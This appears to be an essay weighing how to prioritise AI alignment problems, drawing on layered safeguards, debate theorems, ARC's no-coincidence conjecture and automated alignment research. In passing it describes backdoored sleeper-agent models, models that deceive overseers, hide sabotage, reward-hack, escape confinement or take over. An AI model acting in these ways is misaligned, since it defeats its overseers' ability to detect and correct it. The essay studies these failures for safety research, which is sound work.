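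In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), David Dalrymple, the ARIA programme director, names 13 problems with a shared goal and sketches a single plan, Safeguarded AI, meant to address all of them. Like Guaranteed Safe AI, Safeguarded AI needs a formal model of the world and a safety specification, which here describes what counts as a catastrophe. A superintelligent system would work inside a sealed computer, and people would accept a plan from it only with a proof that the risk of catastrophe stays below some limit.

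The parts of this plan depend on one another. The proof gives little assurance if the program that checks it has a flaw, so Dalrymple wants that program verified too. He would make systems correctable by having them shut down on a timer, so that people can regularly change course. But this works only if the description of a catastrophe is good enough that most people remain physically and mentally intact until the timer runs out. A bad description could therefore undermine the answers to several of the 13 problems.

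The figure of 35% assumes that the ten conditions are independent. If they tend to hold together, perhaps because one discovery about training would secure several, the overall chance could be as high as 90%. It could also be lower than 35% if progress on one condition makes another harder to meet. The list may also leave out a condition. If Großmann is right that well-aligned systems can form harmful groups, meeting all ten conditions in each single system would not be enough.

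### Layered safeguards

Many safety researchers would object that the items on a list are often backups for one another. They compare safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places, so that an accident happens only when the holes line up. Engineers call this defence in depth, and nuclear power plants rely on it. If three independent layers each miss 10% of failures, together they miss

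$$0.1\times 0.1\times 0.1 = 0.1\%.$$

Losing one layer still leaves two that miss only 1%, so an unsolved problem is a setback but not a disaster.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that this depends on the layers failing for different reasons. Real safeguards probably share some causes of failure. Suppose that a common cause, such as a model that can deceive every kind of overseer, defeats all the layers in a share $c$ of cases, and that otherwise they fail independently. If each layer still misses 10% overall, then $n$ layers together miss

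$$c + (1-c)\left(\frac{0.1-c}{1-c}\right)^n.$$

| Cases in which a common cause defeats every layer | Three layers miss | Ten layers miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.00000001% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

A common cause that operates in only 1% of cases makes three layers about eleven times worse, and adding seven more layers hardly helps.

Dung and Mai looked for common causes by comparing seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train language models. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which relies on people's ratings. A second technique uses ratings from another AI, and a third has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three are cheap enough to use, but they share five of the seven weaknesses:

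- The models' abilities may grow too far or too suddenly.
- A model may learn to deceive its trainers early in training.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, may make a model misbehave in many unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment.
- Judging an answer may be no easier than producing it.
- The model may generalise from its alignment training in a dangerous way.

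A company that used all three would have three safeguards that share many of the same weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering are a more promising pair. Representation engineering means finding the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, then strengthening or weakening it. In Dung and Mai's table, the only condition that clearly threatens both is dangerous generalisation. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in the most capable models, or that the two can be combined.

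Other techniques have few weaknesses in theory but sacrifice too much capability. One is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. It would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for some time, so companies would be tempted not to use it. This problem is different from a flaw in a safeguard that companies do use.

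Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and $c$ can't be estimated from the table, because two techniques may both be vulnerable to deception and still fail in different cases. But a funder could use the same method to compare proposals, and might prefer a fairly weak safeguard that fails for new reasons over a stronger one that duplicates what developers already have.

A list-maker can decide which arithmetic applies to an entry by asking what would happen if researchers solved every problem except that one. The entry describes one layer of protection if another safeguard would catch the failure, and a necessary condition if none would. Most lists probably contain both. With ten necessary conditions, each protected by three independent layers that miss 10% of failures, the overall chance of success is about 99%. If each condition's three layers also fail together from a common cause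 in 5% of cases, and the conditions are otherwise independent, the chance falls to about 60%.

### How evenly research covers a list

Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* takes over Dalrymple's 13 problems and counts how many research agendas could help with each.

| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligence can fool human supervisors | 26 |
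| Human values are hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligence can hack software supervisors | 13 |
| Systems with different goals may all seek power and resources | 8 |
| A confined AI might escape | 8 |
| Systems have reasons to resist correction (the problem of corrigibility) | 6 |
| The way people end the danger should be fair to everyone | 4 |
| People cannot bargain with superintelligences as equals | 3 |
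| Humanlike minds are not necessarily safe | 3 |
| Someone else may deploy an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
| Ending the danger may itself take dangerous capabilities | 1 |
| Ending the danger may take plans too complex to understand | 0 |

The counts add up to 128 because an agenda can appear under several problems. The top three problems account for 62% of that total. If all 13 problems had to be solved, the low counts at the bottom of the table would be alarming.

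The counts of agendas per problem are weaker evidence of neglect than they look. According to the *Methodology* of the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, they are based on the reviewers' "best guess" about which problems an agenda would affect if it succeeded, so an agenda with little chance of success counts as much as one that is nearly finished. Agendas also differ in size. The review lists 5 papers for one agenda on evaluating models and 34 for another.

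The review's scope explains some of the low numbers. It covers public technical work from late 2024 to late 2025 and leaves out policy, although laws and treaties may be the main way to stop someone else from deploying an unsafe system first. The reviewers also admit that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that someone can already write a paper about, so they can easily miss early ideas about a confusing problem. Some useful research also fits none of the categories. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* assigned evaluations of models' capabilities to no problem, though it called them a useful input.

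The count is zero partly because of how the reviewers classified the research. Methods that help people supervise work they cannot follow might well help them check a complicated plan, but the reviewers put many of these methods under the problem of fooling human supervisors. Dalrymple hopes to avoid the need for people to check the plan itself by having them check a short specification, while a computer checks that the plan meets it. So a funder who sees a low count should find out whether a related entry already covers the problem before paying for new work on it. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety also calls the 13 problems "noncanonical" and attributes them to one particular view of the field.

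### Whether researchers avoid the hard parts

Equal counts would not satisfy a critic who thinks that most of the agendas don't address the main problem. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares (2022) assessed whether each of more than a dozen approaches would help with one problem that he considers central. He expects that an AI system's abilities will at some point start to generalise very widely but that its alignment will not, which he calls the "sharp left turn". He compares this to human evolution, which selected our ancestors for having children but produced people who invented birth control.

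As a simple test of understanding, Soares asks whether anyone could build a highly capable AI that reliably fills the universe with as much diamond as possible. Building it would be terrible, but diamond is easy to define, so the task isolates the difficulty of aiming a system at any chosen target. He thinks training an AI to be truthful would be harder, because a definition of truthfulness has to cover both what the AI communicates and what people come to believe. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he argued that working out how to aim a highly capable AI at all is harder than deciding where to aim it.

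Soares counted about three approaches supported by MIRI that attacked part of the central problem, and one or two others that might help if they succeeded beyond his expectations. Two more might provide a small boost, and at least nine assumed the problem away or tried to avoid it. He predicted "death by problem not assailed", and he did not think the problem was extraordinarily hard. With a hundred fairly uncorrelated attempts, he would have thought the odds might be favourable, even if he doubted each one. If each of 100 independent attempts had only a 2% chance of success, the probability that at least one would succeed is about 87%.

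The tally is one person's judgement. Soares wrote most of the essay's dialogues with imaginary versions of the researchers, and did not check most of them with the researchers themselves. He also worked at MIRI, which had funded or offered to fund most of the researchers he approved of, though he gives the natural explanation that MIRI funds work it thinks is relevant.

One of the people he criticized, Owen Cotton-Barratt, replied in the comments. Cotton-Barratt had co-written a proposal for truthful AI, and said it was meant to put society in a better position and attract people who might later work on alignment, not to solve the hard part of alignment. He agreed that he was not working on the hard part but did not accept that he had missed the point. The hard part still seemed "slippery" to him, and he feared that if he worked on it too early, he would later consider the work irrelevant.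 He preferred to build up knowledge around it and check from time to time whether it had become clearer.

Others doubt that there will be a sharp left turn. Some training methods that Soares thought inadequate have since worked fairly well on current models. Hubinger, whom Soares had also criticised, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that choosing between the considered values of one Claude model and those of a typical person would be "a pretty close call". But Soares had already said that he did not expect much more warning before the turn. Good behaviour in current models is therefore only weak evidence against his claim, which is hard to test before the turn happens.

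In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano (2026), who founded the Alignment Research Center, makes a milder criticism that doesn't depend on a sudden turn. He sorts most current research into work that shapes how models generalise, work that prevents malicious behaviour, and work that detects misalignment. He calls the bets on generalisation "very correlated", because capable models may learn to do whatever training rewards, regardless of the details. Prevention methods may also fail together once people cannot recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. Detection would still work for a while, but developers might have no good response to what they found.

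Christiano guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. In the earlier table's terms, this is a very large common cause, and more layers of the same kinds would not remove it. A commenter objected that current methods have not aligned even current models, so it makes little sense to ask whether they will keep working. Christiano replied that by "break down" he meant developers could no longer get competitive work from an AI without it taking over. Current methods still meet that standard, but not the commenter's stricter one.

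### Starting with simpler cases

Hilbert would have told alignment researchers to solve simpler problems first, using concepts that generalise. In mathematics, a simpler case is often a logical part of the harder one. If Fermat's claim had been false for cubes, it would have been false altogether. A small AI model is not a logical part of a large one, so a method might work on one and fail on the other.

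Researchers use two main kinds of simpler case. Toy models are small networks or artificial environments that people can examine completely, such as the network that adds five-digit numbers. Model organisms are AI systems that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. In 2024, for example, Hubinger and colleagues gave language models a "backdoor" that made them misbehave only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. Human feedback, training on examples of good behaviour and training against attacks did not reliably remove the backdoor.

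That experiment refutes the claim that standard training will remove any bad behaviour a model has, but it doesn't show how often such behaviour arises by itself. A similar limit applies to an experiment from January 2026, listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. Anthropic trained models to sabotage the company openly and found that its usual audits could catch them. An audit that missed open sabotage would clearly be inadequate, but a model that hides its sabotage would be harder to catch.

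Emergent misalignment is perhaps the best recent example of a simple experiment leading to a more general idea. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that the models also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. Other researchers traced the effect to internal activity associated with "evil" characters the models had learned about early in training. Dung and Mai think representation engineering could probably guard against it. If so, a narrow experiment will have led researchers to both a cause and a remedy to test, which is close to what Hilbert wanted.

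Other results have not carried over. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested a proposal to influence a model's character by adding documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems midway through its training. The documents about bad behaviour made the model less aligned on tests that resembled them. This effect tended to disappear after reasoning training, and it didn't extend to more realistic tests of chatting and acting as an agent, where the two kinds of documents led to similar scores. The result covers one model and one set of documents, and Anthropic had more success with documents about Claude's constitution.

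Anthropic has also had disappointments. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on behalf of the company's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The team has also shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks to research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind made a similar change a year earlier. Both teams had followed something like Hilbert's advice, studying small pieces of a network first in the hope of explaining the whole.

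Separate fixes also have to work together. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked on ten kinds of alignment failure, such as deception and violations of privacy, one at a time. It found training methods that improved the scores on all ten without making the models less capable. But a product needs all ten improvements in one model, and training against one failure can bring back another. An entry that divides a problem this way should therefore include a final test of all the fixes together.

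In a similar debate about brains, one commenter on Soares's essay pointed out that neuroscientists spend much of their time studying animals to understand people. Another replied that they do so mainly for ethical reasons, and that fully understanding a chimpanzee's brain would be useful but might leave a new problem to solve for humans. With AI, people might have very little time to solve the new problem after the first human-level system appeared. On this view, simpler cases are most useful when researchers can say in advance which feature those cases share with the harder one, and can then test that claim on the next larger model while there is still time to change their approach.

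### Attacking a young problem directly

In an online debate about research strategy, some alignment researchers warned that a mathematician who tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis directly would probably waste years, because so many people had already failed that way. But the same reasoning supports a direct approach to a young problem. The first people to consider the Riemann hypothesis were right to try proving it directly, and few people have yet tried to solve alignment from beginning to end.

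Alpöge and Claude's proof of the hypothesis in November 2026 changes what this example shows. The earlier failures were good evidence that the known methods would not work, but little evidence of what a mathematician could do with a much stronger tool. Alignment researchers now have such tools too, so an approach that a few people abandoned ten years ago for lack of labour may be worth trying again, at least where someone can check the result.

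The Weil conjectures, which André Weil posed in 1949 about counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems, give some support to both sides. Weil saw from the start roughly what sort of theory would prove them, and mathematicians worked directly toward that goal for 25 years. Their work also produced a large part of modern algebraic geometry. Much of it came from Alexander Grothendieck, who liked to develop the general theory around a hard problem until it could be solved. Cotton-Barratt had named this approach, the "rising sea", as his own model for alignment. So a direct attack can include a lot of general theory, provided that someone knows which theory would help solve the problem. Alignment researchers agree less about that than Weil's successors did.

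Christiano thinks the Alignment Research Center does know. It wants to explain mechanically why a trained network behaves as it does, the way a physicist explains why billiard balls gather at one end of a table. Developers could then predict how the network would behave in new situations, including whether it tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. The plan assumes that every regular pattern in a computation has an explanation, which he considers very likely. It also assumes that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the pattern, which he thinks is less than 50% likely.

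Christiano puts the chance of achieving the centre's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. Overall, he expects its work to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent of its present level, for example from 20% to 19.6%. This is a small effect for a plan aimed at the core of the problem, but he thinks few other projects offer as much. There is a good chance that the centre will find out within a year if the plan is going to fail.

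Christiano does not want everyone to work this way. He thinks most alignment research should aim at scientific understanding, with a little effort reserved for fundamentally new methods. Some researchers would go further and stop asking how each project leads to the goal. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how people would use their theories. A funder can make room for research guided by curiosity, but such research is difficult to describe as an entry in a list of problems.

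### When a solution also makes AI more capable

Progress on one alignment problem can make the others more urgent if it also speeds up AI development. In the earlier example of ten independent conditions, each with a 90% chance of being met, making one certain raises the overall chance from 35% to 39%. But if the same work brings the deadline closer and lowers each of the other nine from 90% to about 89%, the overall chance falls back to about 35%.

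Researchers have argued about this most over RLHF, which began partly as alignment research and also made language models much more useful. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* notes that an OpenAI model trained with RLHF matched one with about 100 times as many parameters. ChatGPT followed in late 2022, and investment in AI grew rapidly.

Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) as a case of solving "real problems one at a time". He argued that people would not take a speculative failure of human feedback seriously until someone had built the basic method and could show how it failed, and that more ambitious methods such as debate needed the same technical parts. His wild guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models had made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

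A critic in the comments found this hard to believe. He thought ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. Christiano replied that the easy chat interface mattered more, and that ordinary training on good conversations would have had much the same effect. He said people had underestimated language models and would have noticed eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out. He also argued that holding RLHF back could have made later progress more abrupt, since people would have gone on underestimating the models.

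Another objection is that if other people would soon have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did little harm but also little good. This is a strong point, though safety researchers who develop a method early get a head start in studying its failures. Nobody can measure either effect, because we can't observe how 2017 to 2022 would have gone without his work. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* warned that such reasoning can support any conclusion, and that researchers will be tempted to conclude that their own work is good on balance. Someone who doesn't expect to receive the grant should therefore make the estimate for a list entry.

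Mathematicians seldom have this worry, because few theorems help anyone do harm. Cryptography is the main exception. RSA, a widely used method of encryption, is secure only as long as nobody can quickly find the prime factors of very large numbers. A fast way to do so would be a major mathematical discovery, but it would also let people read private messages. A proof that P equals NP might not come with a practical algorithm, but if it did, it could be even more damaging.

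Before publishing a weakness, a cryptographer can sometimes warn the people who depend on the code and give them time to change it. Alignment researchers can also withhold a dangerous detail, but this helps little when the useful part of their work is what speeds up AI development. For example, customers wanted models trained with human feedback because those models were better at doing what people asked.

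## Turning parts of alignment into checkable problems

Researchers can state a few alignment problems mathematically, and a proof then settles them regardless of which models companies are building. For years this work attracted few people, because it was slow, needed scarce specialists and gave answers that were several steps away from any real system. AI systems that prove theorems have made the work much faster, but applying a theorem to a real system still takes those steps, and a list-maker needs to examine them for each problem.

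### Probabilities for unproved statements

Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 agenda included the problem of logical uncertainty, which is how a reasoner should assign a probability to a mathematical statement that it hasn't had time to prove or refute. Under ordinary probability theory, anyone who is certain of the axioms must be certain of everything that follows from them. The axioms determine the trillionth digit of $\pi$, so the statement that this digit is 7 must have a probability of 0 or 1. But 10% would be a more sensible answer for someone who hasn't computed the digit.

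The task was to define "sensibly", and *Logical Induction* (2016) did so in terms of betting. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains that each sentence $\phi$ has a share that is worth \$1 if $\phi$ is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner's probability for $\phi$ on day $n$, written $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$, is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. Meanwhile, a theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proved sentences.

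A trader is a strategy, computable in polynomial time (roughly, a manageable number of steps), that looks at the prices each day and decides how many shares $T_i(\phi)$ to buy or sell. Let $W(\phi)$ be 1 if $\phi$ is true and 0 if it is false. After $n$ days the trader's net worth is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{\phi} T_i(\phi)\,\bigl(W(\phi)-\mathbb{P}_i(\phi)\bigr).$$

Nobody knows the truth value of every sentence, so the definition uses every assignment $W$ of true or false to sentences that fits the proofs found so far and obeys simple rules, such as never making both $\phi$ and "not $\phi$" true. A trader exploits the market if its net worth never falls below some fixed limit under any of these assignments but can grow without bound. The prices form a *logical inductor* if no trader can exploit them.

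For example, suppose the prices of $\phi$ and "not $\phi$" stayed at 45 cents each. A trader could buy both for 90 cents every day and gain 10 cents without risk, because exactly one of them is worth \$1. A logical inductor's prices for the two sentences therefore have to approach a total of \$1. A simpler market would pay out only when someone proves a sentence, but *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that its prices would measure provability. If neither $\phi$ nor "not $\phi$" had a proof, both shares would be worthless.

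"Logical Induction" (2016) proved that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm for one. The algorithm works through a list of all possible traders, caps what each can lose and merges them into a single trader. Traders' orders can't jump as prices change, so a fixed-point theorem guarantees that there are prices at which the merged trader has nothing to gain. The algorithm posts prices very close to these and uses them as its probabilities. These probabilities come to reflect many patterns long before anyone could check the individual cases. The algorithm also comes to assign accurate probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, while avoiding the usual paradoxes of self-reference.

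"Logical Induction" settled the formal problem, mostly by finding the right definition. But its guarantees concern the long run, so the probabilities might be inaccurate for longer than anyone can wait. The algorithm is also much too slow to use. Applying the theorem to a trained model would require showing that the model's probabilities behave like a logical inductor's on the questions that matter, and that they do so early enough. Even then, the model could have any goals, since accurate beliefs are as useful for sabotage as for honest work.

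### The no-coincidence conjecture

The British mathematician Gowers has proposed that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of $\pi$ were 3s instead of the expected 10%, we would expect to find an explanation. The Alignment Research Center believes something similar about trained neural networks, which do far better at their tasks than random networks. In 2025, its paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned this belief into a formal conjecture, partly because other researchers disagreed with the belief and the informal version was hard to argue about.

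The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which are arrangements of simple logical operations that turn a string of $3n$ bits into another string of $3n$ bits and never give two inputs the same output. A circuit has property $P$ if no input that ends in $n$ zeros produces an output that also ends in $n$ zeros. There are $2^{2n}$ such inputs. If the circuit scrambled them at random, each would have a chance of $2^{-n}$ of producing $n$ final zeros, so the chance that none did would be

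$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

With $n=5$ there are 1,024 inputs, and about 32 of them should produce an output that ends in five zeros. The chance that none do is roughly one in 80 trillion. Yet some circuits have property $P$ for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones.

The centre conjectures that a computer can always check the reason quickly. More exactly, it conjectures that some polynomial-time algorithm $V$, which reads a circuit and a string of advice about it, meets two conditions:

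- For every circuit with property $P$, some advice of polynomial length makes $V$ accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes $V$ accept.

$V$ is allowed to wrongly accept a few circuits that lack property $P$, so it is less strict than a proof checker. If $V$ were allowed no such mistakes, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists expect to be false. If NP = coNP were true, every circuit with property $P$ would have a short proof that it has the property.

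An earlier draft was about circuits that output 1 for every input. The centre abandoned it partly because $V$ could do well by running the circuit on a few random inputs, without advice or insight into the circuit. The centre would also revise the present version if somebody found a similar trick. The maintainers of the Lean collection now require this check for unwelcome answers.

The conjecture remains open, though other researchers have extended it. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose replacing the circuits with very wide neural networks with random weights. They prove that the outputs of such networks are nearly independent exactly when the function each unit applies averages to zero over normally distributed inputs. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under a further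 assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself.

The Alignment Research Center suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the usual axioms of set theory, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property $P$ by luck. It would be content with a particular $V$ that seemed to work. It also thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than to be false for an unsatisfying reason, so it would learn more from a refutation than from a proof. A refutation might lead it to give up on explaining networks in this way and choose another direction.

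A proof of the conjecture would still be a long way from a safe AI system. It would guarantee that good advice exists but not show how to find it, and it would apply only to circuits and random inputs. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes what else the plan needs, starting with methods for estimating a network's average behaviour from its weights at least as efficiently as by running it on random inputs. The centre already has one such method for a simple kind of network with random weights. These methods could matter a great deal for failures too rare to show up in testing, because a developer might be able to estimate their probability from the weights.

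Trained weights are harder to analyse than random ones, because training may have put almost any structure into them. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals no more than running it. If a network's weights were scrambled like that, studying the finished network would be hopeless, so the centre plans to watch the structure form during training. The estimates also have to work for the requests people really make, which nobody can describe with a formula.

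Finally, the developer needs a mathematical definition of good behaviour to train the model towards. The essay calls this the most neglected part of the agenda. The centre would also like to detect when a model gets good results for the wrong reasons, but nobody has managed to turn this goal into a precise conjecture.

The estimation problems may be more useful to a list-maker than the conjecture is. Each type of network needs its own method, and the centre says it can hand these problems to academics who already understand one type well. Each problem has a fairly clear test of success, and a negative result would also be informative.

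### Theorems about debate

Theorists have also proved results about debate between AI systems. Suppose a judge knows only the rules of chess and wants to find out whether White can force a win. One adviser cannot prove it by showing a single line of play, since Black might have had a better reply. If two advisers play against each other, the judge only has to see whether White wins. With perfect play on both sides, the result gives the correct answer.

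In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proved a general version of this. A judge limited to polynomial time can settle the questions in NP by checking one adviser's argument. If the same judge watches two advisers debate perfectly, the judge can settle the questions in PSPACE, which theorists believe is a much larger class.

Perfect play may take far more computing power than any AI has. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras answered part of this objection in 2023 by designing debates in which the honest side can win using a polynomial number of steps even if its opponent uses exponentially many. But a dishonest debater can still build a thousand-step argument with one wrong step that can't be found without solving an intractable problem. An honest opponent who challenges a step at random will nearly always miss it.

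*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) lets the honest side express doubt without locating the error. One debater, the prover, divides the claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each, and the prover then has to pick one where it thinks the estimate is wrong. Suppose the estimator gives each of the thousand steps a probability of 99.9%. If errors in different steps are independent, the chance that the whole argument is right is

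$$0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%.$$

The judge now has good reason to doubt the conclusion. The dishonest prover can't easily object, because it may not know which step is wrong either.

The same tactic works against an honest prover whose thousand steps are all correct. Nobody can easily tell a 99.9% probability from 100%, but over a thousand steps the difference makes a certain conclusion doubtful. The theorem therefore assumes that a true claim has at least one stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend on such tiny differences. Short arguments and those with independent lines of support are more likely to be stable than long chains. Under this assumption, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent. According to the acknowledgements of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Lean exposed gaps in one author's understanding of earlier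 drafts.

Theorems of this kind establish that honesty can be a winning strategy. A developer who wanted to rely on one would need further assumptions. Training would have to find strategies close to the winning ones, and the judge would have to be right about the small questions at the end of a debate. Random mistakes by the judge may average out, but a clever debater can steer every argument towards a mistake that people make regularly. The important questions must also have stable arguments, and nobody knows how many do. Even if all this holds, the model might debate honestly in training and then behave differently on a job where no opponent is watching.

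These assumptions are good candidates for a list because people can study each one separately. Psychologists can measure how often judges make the same mistake, and experimenters can collect true claims and look for stable arguments. If an assumption turns out to be false, theorists will know that the next protocol can't rely on it.

### Guaranteed safety and its critics

Guaranteed Safe AI, and Dalrymple's plan for Safeguarded AI, would make the safety of a whole system into something that a computer can check. Let $S$ be the system, $M$ a mathematical model of the world around it, and $H$ the set of outcomes that a safety specification forbids. The verifier has to prove that

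$$\Pr\nolimits_M(H \mid S) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a very small number. Such a proof would cover every situation in the model, including those that no tester thought of. It would also avoid the problem of evaluation awareness, because a system cannot make a valid proof misleading by behaving well while people watch.

Großmann's objection, that the guarantee is only as good as the model and the specification, can be expressed numerically. If there is a chance $\delta$ that $M$ leaves out something important, the guaranteed bound on real-world risk is no better than about $\varepsilon+\delta$. Suppose someone proves that the risk is below one in a billion, but experts give a 1% chance that the world model is seriously wrong. The bound on real-world risk is then about 1%, and a proven bound a thousand times lower would leave it almost unchanged.

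A model can leave out ordinary features of the system it describes. A proof that an operating-system kernel is correct assumes that the processor behaves as described. In 2018 researchers announced that many processors leaked secrets through the timing of their operations, which the usual descriptions left out. The proofs were still valid, but they didn't rule out attacks that used timing. A model of how people might use advice from an AI would have far more gaps than a model of a chip.

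The specification is just as difficult if it has to cover everything people care about. The Alignment Research Center notes in its essay that no concise set of mathematical rules has ever captured morality well. Dalrymple asks for less, since his specification only has to describe a catastrophe. But a world model detailed enough to predict catastrophes might be too long for people to read, and if an AI wrote it, somebody would have to check that the AI had left nothing out.

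Supporters can reply that many dangerous jobs are narrower than this. A system that balances a power grid could have a specification about voltages, and engineers have modelled grids for decades. If they are unsure of a value, they can ask for a proof that holds across its plausible range. This seems right, and it is a good reason to fund such projects. The critics also seem right that nobody knows how to write a convincing guarantee for a general-purpose assistant. A list of alignment problems should therefore specify the setting and have separate entries for the world model, the specification and the proof. So far, AI has made only the proof much easier to produce.

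### When AI can solve what people can state

OpenAI's agents needed 88 hours for their Navier–Stokes proof. Alpöge and Claude took about six weeks over the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for 167 years. A formal problem on an alignment list could now be solved before a funder finishes reviewing applications to work on it.

The ability to reject bad answers automatically matters as much as the speed. If a thousand AI agents attempt a theorem and 999 fail, Lean can reject the failures with little effort. If they write a thousand proposals for supervising advanced AI, an expert who needs a week to judge each one will take about 19 years to judge them all. A funder can therefore pay for many attempts at a formal problem but will soon run out of people to judge answers to an informal one.

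Solvers that work this fast also find flaws in a problem's wording. The Erdős database now has roughly 220 more resolved entries than it did in Willems's first snapshot. AI systems found some of the new solutions, people found others, and a few problems already had answers in old papers. A few more were easier, as worded, than anyone had intended. In November 2025, for example, the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave problem 124 to Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean, and had a correct proof within hours.

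One case of the problem is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of distinct powers of 3, distinct powers of 4 and distinct powers of 7. The general question allows any bases $d_1,\dots,d_r$ with

$$\frac{1}{d_1-1}+\dots+\frac{1}{d_r-1}\ge 1,$$

and here $\frac12+\frac13+\frac16=1$. The wording that Aristotle worked from let the solver use the number 1, which is the zeroth power of every base. A harder version excludes it.

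Allowing 1 makes the problem almost routine. Put all the powers in order of size. By a known result called Brown's criterion, every positive whole number is a sum of distinct entries from such a list if the list begins with 1 and no entry $N$ exceeds the sum of the earlier ones by more than 1. The powers of $d$ that are smaller than $N$, including 1, add up to at least $(N-1)/(d-1)$. For 3, 4 and 7 together, the earlier entries therefore add up to at least

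$$(N-1)\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac16\right)=N-1,$$

which is exactly enough. Tao observed that Erdős had left out an important condition in two of the three papers where he posed the problem, and that nobody had noticed how easy this made it. Aristotle had answered the question it was given. The harder version still needed a different proof.

As with option C of the Navier–Stokes problem, the mistake did no damage, because people could read the short statement and see what was missing from the proof. A similar mistake in an alignment problem could be harder to notice. If a debate theorem left out a condition that real judges never meet, it could pass every check in Lean and still give a developer false confidence.

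### AI agents on measurable alignment failures

AI agents have also made progress on some alignment problems that have a score but no formal statement. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had Claude agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The score was performance gap recovered, which is 1 when no gap remains. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that nine agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined research, for about \$18,000.

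In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of ten alignment failures, from deception to reward hacking. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They searched the literature, proposed training methods, tried each on a small open model for about 30 minutes and shared their results. A method's score on each benchmark was the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero.

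The best methods improved the scores for all ten failures. They also did better on a benchmark that the agents never saw, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each, and supplied 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about \$4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid \$150.

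However, the contest favoured the agents. The researchers submitted each idea once and could not adjust it after seeing a result, while the reported AI method was the best of about 150 attempts. Because the score was a geometric mean, a poor result on one benchmark could reduce an idea's whole score to zero, even if a second attempt might have fixed the problem. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

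In another experiment, they started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, so the human ideas added little once someone had set the benchmarks.

The capability check was also rather loose. A method failed only if its score for following instructions dropped by more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores fell in all ten cases, by around 10 to 12 points in five of them. Because ten separate fixes might not work together, a later test had Claude Sonnet 5 spend about 60 hours working on all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on alignment audits, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training.

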